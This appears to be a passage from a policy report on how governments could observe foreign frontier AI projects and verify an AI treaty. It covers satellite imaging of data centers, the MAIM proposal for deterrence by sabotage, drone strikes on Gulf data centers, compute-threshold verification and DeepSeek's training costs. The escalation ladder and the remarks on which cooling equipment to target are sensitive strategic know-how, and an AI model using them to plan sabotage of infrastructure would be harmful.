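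It is harder still to tell what the chips are for. Intelligence analysts have long distinguished a rival's capabilities from its intentions. Tanks near a border show that an army could invade but not that its government has decided to. A data center is more ambiguous because it has many peaceful uses. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was in fact preparing a national cloud computing service. American agencies could also make the opposite mistake and miss a powerful new model design that required no unusual purchases.

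Agencies learn least from outside observation about how capable a project's AI is. Even after aircraft had collected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb, the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts. The institute thinks people may accept only gradually that someone has built a superintelligence. Anyone can test a model once its developer publishes it, but until then an agency needs a source inside the company. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it has not released and that outsiders have "limited visibility into their true capabilities".

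More information doesn't necessarily help. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the United States had plenty of evidence in 1941 that Japan was preparing an attack, but that the useful pieces (signals) were mixed with a much larger amount of irrelevant or misleading information (noise). The signals were easy to pick out only after the attack, when everyone knew what to look for.

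The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists signs of DeepSeek's progress that American agencies could have noticed before its models became famous in January 2025. Chinese newspapers had profiled the company in 2023, and its home city, Hangzhou, offered developers up to $34 million a year in computing subsidies. The article acknowledges that this is hindsight. Many Chinese startups had flattering profiles and local subsidies, and DeepSeek's 1,950-square-meter office, also on the list, would hardly have stood out. Gigawatt sites are a much clearer signal because they are rare, but that clarity may lead analysts to give too little attention to developers without one.

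### Satellite images that anyone can buy

Until the 1990s, governments had a near monopoly on detailed satellite images. In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used images from the company Planet to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. Another field of silos had become public that June. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, who wrote about the discoveries for Good Authority, think the US military probably knew about the silos long before. After the researchers published their finding, US Strategic Command all but confirmed it on Twitter, which it could do without revealing what its own satellites can see.

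Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg argue that such discoveries leave leaders less freedom. A government that finds a rival's secret itself can raise it privately or wait, but one that reads about it in the news may face public pressure to respond. This applies to data centers too. Epoch AI publishes its estimates for Chinese sites, so neither government can decide when the public learns about them.

China also has commercial imaging satellites. In June 2026 Changguang Satellite, which the United States had sanctioned for allegedly helping Iran, posted sharp images of the headquarters of Nvidia and Apple in California. A spokesman called them "routine satellite news" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*). Images of an office building reveal almost nothing about Nvidia's chips, but the company can also photograph the data center in Abilene and count its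 cooling fans.

Satellite companies can restrict access to their images. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet delayed its images of parts of the Middle East by 14 days, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. A delay that long is a serious problem for tracking missile launchers, but it matters very little when monitoring a building that takes two years to finish.

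Scientific American also describes how armies try to deceive satellites. Russia has painted silhouettes of its bombers on runways, and both sides in Ukraine have used inflatable or wooden tanks. A fake gigawatt data center would cost much more. At Epoch's prices, the building, land and utility works would cost about $12 billion without servers, and the operator would also have to produce heat to fool a thermal camera.

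### What is known about American agencies

Most of what the US government has published about monitoring foreign AI is instructions to agencies, with very little about what they have found. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* tells agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that could affect national security. It gives the job jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body.

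The annual defense act for fiscal year 2026 goes further and mentions AGI by name. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to study where adversaries are heading with advanced AI, including any attempt to develop AGI (DefenseScoop, 2025, reporting on the bill before it passed). The committee was to be created by April 1, 2026, and its report is due on January 31, 2027. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed, though this may mean little because the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. Basumallik and colleagues are more concerned that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that busy officials may delegate the work to people with less authority.

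Agencies also need people who can judge a foreign model. In testimony for the House science committee, Tim Fist said that the government's first reaction to DeepSeek relied entirely on the company's own account of what its model could do. He called for a permanent team of experts who would use research papers, code and other indirect evidence to predict the abilities of unreleased models. American AI companies employ many of the people who could do this, but The Cipher Brief wrote in 2025 that intelligence officers had to go through an onerous bureaucratic process before they could approach American companies.

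### A proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives an influential answer to what a government should do if its agencies conclude that a rival is close to superintelligence. In it, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that states will threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, and that this could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

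A state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat every rival, even nuclear powers. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from an all-out attempt. The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. MAIM relies on preemption instead, so it can work even if a state never learns who sabotaged its project.

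The threatened attacks form a ladder from quiet to violent:

| Step | What the attacker would target | Does the attacker need to locate a site? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | A developer's staff, networks and plans | Not necessarily |
| Covert sabotage | Training software, data or models | Not necessarily |
| Overt cyberattack | A data center's cooling or power supply | Usually |
| Physical attack | The data center itself | Yes |
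| Wider hostilities | Assets that have nothing to do with AI | No |

Visible sites matter most for physical attacks, which make the milder threats hard to ignore. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground. Under the original proposal, states would also build them in remote areas so that an attack would not kill civilians nearby.

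Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state is supposed to be able to find its rival's most valuable equipment. With nuclear weapons, the usual concern is that this ability would be destabilizing. Igor Morić of Princeton University told Scientific American that if the United States always knew where China's mobile missile launchers were, China might lose its ability to retaliate and the balance would become less stable.

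Yudkowsky had once expected a team in a basement to build AGI unnoticed. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an international halt to frontier AI development and wrote that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He proposed using the threat of attack to enforce an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think threats could work without a treaty and might lead to one.

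### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, since everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line for AI be a large number of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit, though this restraint may have other explanations.

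MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. This objection has become more concrete because AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and none has announced a date when people stopped being involved.

Overhead images also cannot show whether a project has crossed the proposed red line. Arnold warns that a government might therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks.

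Their longer-term solution is for states to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals open their data centers to inspection. AI tools might eventually help check what runs there. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs a credible threat to get inspections, but it can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without them. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. Outsiders can observe these far more easily, but this line would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI.

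The third dispute is about escalation. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because a developer can save copies of a model during training and restart from one after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. If a state believes that superintelligence would make it permanently secure, a delay may not deter it, and its rivals would have to threaten something worse. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attempt to dominate everyone else is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. They also argue that repeated small attacks would slow the project and show its leaders that worse could follow, giving them chances to stop.

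*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that the danger of escalation rises under both deterrence and an open race, and predicts that deterrence will be temporary because hardware and methods will keep improving. This supports part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. But an already dangerous race could become more dangerous if each side prepares to attack the other's data centers, and Hendrycks and Khoja have not shown that these threats would reduce the danger overall.

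Others at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States' AI industry more resilient, so that the country has less to fear if a rival gets ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two powers.

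### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The 2026 war with Iran brought the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company's data centers, according to the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, Amazon said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026). Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the strikes took two of the three zones in its Emirates region offline at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. About 60 cloud services had problems, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and the outages affected banks, payments and delivery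 apps.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and linked it to the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has publicly established whether the attacks disrupted any of it.

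Kahn notes that fences and guards protect data centers from people on the ground but not from drones. An attacker could disable a data center without hitting its servers. "If you knock out some of the chillers you can take them fully offline," said Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Epoch counts chillers to estimate a site's power, so the images it uses also show an attacker where to aim.

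A month later Iran threatened a much larger AI site, the one-gigawatt Stargate campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. On April 3 its Revolutionary Guard released a video with satellite images of the campus and the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", as described in Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). Iran said it would destroy the campus if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). DataCentreNews UK (2026) reported that, as of April 7, the campus was not yet operating and no attack on it had been confirmed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* also mentions an alleged further strike on Amazon's Bahrain site.

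These events support one premise of MAIM, that a state can disable a data center with ordinary weapons. They provide much less evidence about whether threats can restrain an AI project. Iran attacked during a war that had already begun, and it threatened Stargate to protect its own infrastructure, not to stop OpenAI from training a model.

The owner of a visible site can try to defend it. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, suggested that companies building in the Middle East may need missile defense. The owner could also spread the chips over several places, which would make them harder to destroy in one raid but make training less efficient.

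## What visible sites allow an AI treaty to verify

States could agree to limit what they train instead of threatening one another's data centers. Few would accept a limit unless they could check that their rivals were observing it. That check requires both completeness, which means knowing about every site with enough chips to break the limit, and correctness, which means knowing that the declared sites do only what their owners report. Satellite images help a great deal with completeness, at least for large sites, but very little with correctness.

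### What happens inside a declared site

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors also have to account for all the computing at a known site. An owner could describe several training runs truthfully and leave out another. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so if 1% of that went unreported:

8 × 10^27 FLOP × 0.01 = 8 × 10^25 FLOP

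That is four times the compute used to train GPT-4, at a site that everyone knows about.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance with an AI treaty. Three use hardware: chips that record their own activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images only as a supplement to these methods.

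The method that uses sensors resembles a financial audit. The owner declares what the chips computed. Inspectors repeat parts of that work on a small, secure group of chips that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same results. They then add up how much computing the declared work should have taken and compare it with the total implied by the sensors. If the chips did more than the declarations explain, the owner has left something out. The weak point is that an owner might invent code and data that pass these partial checks, and nobody has yet developed reliable tests for such fakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* takes a different approach, and

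 this 2026 paper proposes monitoring only the link between a data center and the outside world. It leaves undeclared sites out of its scope entirely.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellites and spying, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state tries to prove that it is complying. They think unilateral methods can show broadly what a rival is doing, including its investment in computing and power, but are of limited use for checking what its computers do. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That work would include putting monitoring devices in data centers and building one data center that both sides had inspected, where they could compare confidential records.

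The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is more optimistic in *AI 2040*, a scenario it released in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In it, the United States and China adopt "Plan A", move nearly all their AI chips into data centers that the other side can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, allows one to two years for the monitoring technology. That seems short, since Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

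Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the plan would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. For a gigawatt site that costs $38 billion, that is $38 million to $380 million.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection of sites as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The easiest rule to verify is a complete shutdown, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips have no power. Satellites could help, since a large site with cold cooling equipment can't be doing much computing. But a shutdown would also stop all harmless uses of the chips.

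### Limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

How much a treaty can rely on satellites depends on where it sets the limit on training compute. The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, because a developer could otherwise start from a powerful model and improve it.

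Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three other proposals from 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

Suppose that a country hides 10,000 H100 chips, about the smallest site that satellites reliably find. The MIRI draft rates an H100 by its speed on 16-bit numbers, which is half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, the site could do this much in a year:

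10,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million s ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

| Limit on a training run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 29 days | 800 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 8 years | 80,000 |

Training in 8-bit would halve these times and chip numbers, which doesn't change the conclusion. Under the loosest limit, a country trying to cheat within a year would need a site of roughly 80 megawatts, which satellites have a good chance of finding. Under the strictest limit, it would need only 80 chips, far too few for satellites to find.

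Looser limits are easier to verify, but they permit more dangerous training. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining used an estimated 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, so a limit of 10^27 FLOP would hold companies to only slightly less compute than they already use. Scher and colleagues chose a much lower limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Their limit is below the 4 × 10^24 FLOP they give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

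Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP/s, and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit anything above 10^20 FLOP/s. These limits equal the 16-bit speed of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A speed limit is easier to verify by satellite than a limit on total FLOP, because speed depends on chips and power, while the total also depends on how long a run lasts, which satellite images don't show.

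The MIRI draft deals with small sites by banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take a long time to break the main limit:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds, or five years

Satellites can't enforce a rule like this. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for the chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

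Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as limits get lower. Inspectors can watch each chip at a declared site however low the limit is, and they can track new chips from the few factories that make them. If both systems worked, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. But if that search failed, the treaty would cover "only the compute that actors choose to show".

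### How many chips would stay hidden

A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under a treaty, but says nobody knows the real number. Some owners might hide chips before the treaty took effect, or a covert project might buy and modify gaming GPUs. The guess assumes that governments fear superintelligence enough to accept invasive inspections.

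According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records should lead to many of the others. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both the American search and the Chinese diversion are competent.

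Even a small percentage could be a lot of chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and the median estimate for the diversion is about 1.5 million, more than Colossus 2 has now. The table shows how long each hidden stock would take to reach the loosest limit if its owner could run all of it together:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
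|---|---|---|
| MIRI author's guess, low end | 10,000 | 8 years |
| MIRI author's guess, high end | 500,000 | 59 days |
| Chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced | 1,000,000 | 29 days |
| Plan A, median for a Chinese diversion | 1,500,000 | 20 days |

The MIRI range therefore runs from a minor nuisance to a project that could break any of the proposed limits within two months. However, a single site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need hundreds of megawatts, and satellites would probably reveal it, so the owner would have to spread the chips across several sites to hide them. Satellites may be more useful for forcing owners to do this than for finding all the hidden chips.

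Smuggling gives some idea of whether 98.5% is realistic. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought about 3% of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025, twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss. The comparison is a little unfair because China would have promised under a treaty to help find such chips, though that help would be of little use if the Chinese government were hiding the chips itself.

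Phones and home computers are a smaller concern. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of these devices worldwide, more than any government could enlist secretly.

The two groups disagree about whether the share or the number of hidden chips matters. Under Plan A, the permitted data centers keep growing and their AI keeps improving, so a covert project has to overtake them with a tiny fraction of their compute. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that this would take more than a decade. Scher and colleagues want AI to stop advancing. A covert project would then only have to reach a dangerous level, however slowly, so they argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips determines the risk. Each group is right about its own proposal. A halt makes a given number of hidden chips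 more valuable, while Plan A leaves far more chips that a government could seize if the deal collapsed.

Hidden chips also wear out, so the MIRI author expects their number to fall over time, but knows of no good estimate of how fast.

### Progress that needs few chips

Improvements in training methods are a more serious problem for any treaty based on chips. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall a thousandfold in just over six years:

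ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

What takes 10^27 FLOP today would then take 10^24. A treaty that began with the loosest limit and lowered it to keep the same abilities out of reach would have the verification problems of the strictest limit by early 2033. The 16-chip rule would become unworkable even sooner, because the same trend would lower its limit from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

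For this reason the MIRI draft would restrict research as well as training. Controlling chips would not be enough, because developing many new methods takes very few of them. In early research that the MIRI author cites, about two-thirds of recent innovations took less computing power to develop and test than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP, so the draft would not require their developers to report the experiments.

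However, developers often have to test new methods at a larger scale to see whether they work, and the draft offers some protection at that stage. It would let developers use only approved techniques in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check the code. A covert project could still invent a method on a few chips, but testing it at scale on monitored chips would risk discovery.

The rest of the plan depends on monitoring people. The MIRI author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, progress in frontier methods would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. Governments could interview these researchers and place auditors in their companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines 28 possible verification methods and acknowledges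 that such work could also guide evaders.

This argument was more convincing when people did nearly all the research. The MIRI author wrote that AI systems were not yet driving progress, and that verification would be harder if they were. Now that AI does part of the research, a government with hidden chips could use some to run AI researchers, which don't attend conferences, resign or talk to inspectors.

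A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A repeated Steven Byrnes's warning that a much more efficient algorithm could make monitoring large data centers nearly useless. The commenter proposed criminalizing the spread of advanced AI research and having the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out.

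Plan A also tries to slow research, partly by requiring companies to publish their methods so that they gain less from discovering new ones. But publication gives those methods to anyone with hidden chips. Because a covert project can copy a method more easily than it can build a data center, the plan relies mainly on adding chips to make permitted AI more capable.

A third commenter would dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them, and expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give their owner a greater advantage in a world with few other chips.

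### How much verification is enough

Negotiators faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests. Aircraft could detect tests in the atmosphere, as they had in 1949, but small underground tests were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on a seismometer. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. In 1961 it asked for 20 inspections a year, and by early 1963 it was willing to accept seven. The Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

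Seismologists could tell the negotiators how many tremors would be ambiguous, but not whether seven inspections were enough. That depended on how much a country could gain from a few small secret tests, and on how large a risk of exposure would deter it. The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty that had none. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside, but still allowed them underground. President Kennedy told Americans that secret violations were possible but that unrestricted testing was a greater risk, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Both countries then carried out hundreds of underground tests.

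An AI treaty could make the same compromise and restrict only sites large enough for satellites to find. Countries could verify it without letting in any inspectors, but they would remain free to train models at smaller sites.

A stricter treaty would need a decision about acceptable risk. Parshall calls the detection goal "largely a political decision" that should depend on how the evader weighs risk and reward. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run divided among 131 small sites, a 95% chance of catching it took about 2,650 inspections a year. If governments were satisfied with a 50% chance:

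1 − 0.5^(1/131) ≈ 0.53%

0.53% × 235,000 sites ÷ 2 years ≈ 620 inspections a year

A 50% chance of exposure might deter a government that has a lot to lose from sanctions, but perhaps not one that expects superintelligence to make it permanently secure.

The main difference from the test ban is the stakes. A few small secret explosions would not have transformed the balance of power in 1963, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Leaders who agreed with them would demand much more certainty, and the MIRI author expects these leaders to get it by threatening to destroy AI infrastructure they could not inspect. Less worried leaders might accept weaker checks, but they would also have less reason to sign a treaty.

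Better technology can change what is politically possible. Harack and colleagues note that new ways to verify missiles late in the Cold War widened the options for arms control and eventually enabled the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not published any agreement that provides for verification. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios story *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human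 control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. The commitment would also be very hard to verify from outside, since satellite images can't show whether a person or a program chose a target.

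A limit on the size or number of large data centers would be much easier to check, but neither government has announced that it is negotiating one. Some preparation for verification doesn't require an agreement. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data center, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor a foreign country's AI compute without its help.

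## DeepSeek and surprise from a developer with less compute

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had trained its underlying model on only about two thousand chips. If R1 surprised informed outsiders, a developer can get close to the frontier without building anything that would stand out in satellite images. But DeepSeek had already published a good deal about itself.

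### What was public before January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015. In May 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that the fund had built a computer with 1,100 GPUs in 2019 and another with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, in 2021. At most five companies in China then had more than 10,000 GPUs. Liang told 于 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. One of Liang's business partners, recalling his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster, said "We didn't take him seriously" (Fortune, 2025, quoting the *Financial Times*).

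In August 2024 DeepSeek's own engineers described the larger computer in detail. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, give the number of servers and the power that each one draws:

1,250 servers × 2,500 W ≈ 3.1 MW

This figure leaves out cooling, storage and networking. It is roughly the capacity of the largest site that Clymer's satellite classifier missed, so DeepSeek's papers would have been a much better source on its chips than satellite images.

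DeepSeek's V2 model had already attracted attention that May. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies responded by cutting their own prices. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, explains that a new design had reduced part of the model's memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. It also quotes the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, who thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expected Chinese models to become a force like Chinese drones and electric cars.

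On November 20, 2024, DeepSeek released R1-Lite, an early version of R1. ChinaTalk's editors wrote that it had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". By December 31, the general technology blog ArnoldIT had covered the news in *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024).

### What V3 and R1 cost

R1 is a further-trained version of V3, which DeepSeek released on December 26, 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which saves a lot of computation. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

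2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4. The gigawatt site from the earlier calculation could do it in an hour.

The reported figures are plausible for a run of this size, though some people doubted them. They imply that the chips averaged about 17% of their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is not suspiciously high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported, and concluded that V3 follows the known relationship between a model's size and the compute needed to train it.

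The $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs, but many readers overlooked this. It also excludes salaries and most of the cost of owning the chips. High-Flyer had spent 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on its A100 computer alone.

How much did the research cost? Denain and Wu's estimates for three other developers put final runs at 9.6% to 22.6% of such spending. If DeepSeek was similar, its total was:

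$5.576 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $25 million

$5.576 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $58 million

Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Even the highest estimate is far less than a gigawatt site would cost.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1 only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It reported a cost of $294,000, using 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days with all 512 chips running. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller model.

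### What was surprising

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment". CTV News recalled that investors dumped technology shares because they worried that cheaper models would threaten Nvidia and other leading companies. Nvidia's market value fell sharply in a single day. Yet the V3 report, which gave the $5.6 million figure in its introduction, had already been online for a month.

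| Possible surprise | Earliest public evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek existed and wanted to build AGI | Chinese interview, May 2023 |
| It had thousands of advanced chips | The same interview, and its own paper in August 2024 |
| It was unusually efficient | V2, May 2024 |
| It was close to the best American models | R1-Lite, November 2024 |

DeepSeek's existence and ambition surprised only people who had not been following Chinese AI. The company had also disclosed its A100s, but not its total number of chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed in 2024 that it had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, five times the number of A100s it had disclosed.

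Efficiency is harder to judge because it depends on the comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes its performance as comparable or worse. But Llama was a generous benchmark. Liang had said months earlier that its design was about two generations behind the best. A comparison with GPT-4 makes V3 look less exceptional. The compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from the Center for a New American Security. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4:

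2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 2^(21/8) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is almost exactly what V3 used. The match is partly luck, since GPT-4 finished training well before its release. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported results comparable to the later GPT-4o, so V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. OpenAI has since done something similar with its open model gpt-oss, which took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

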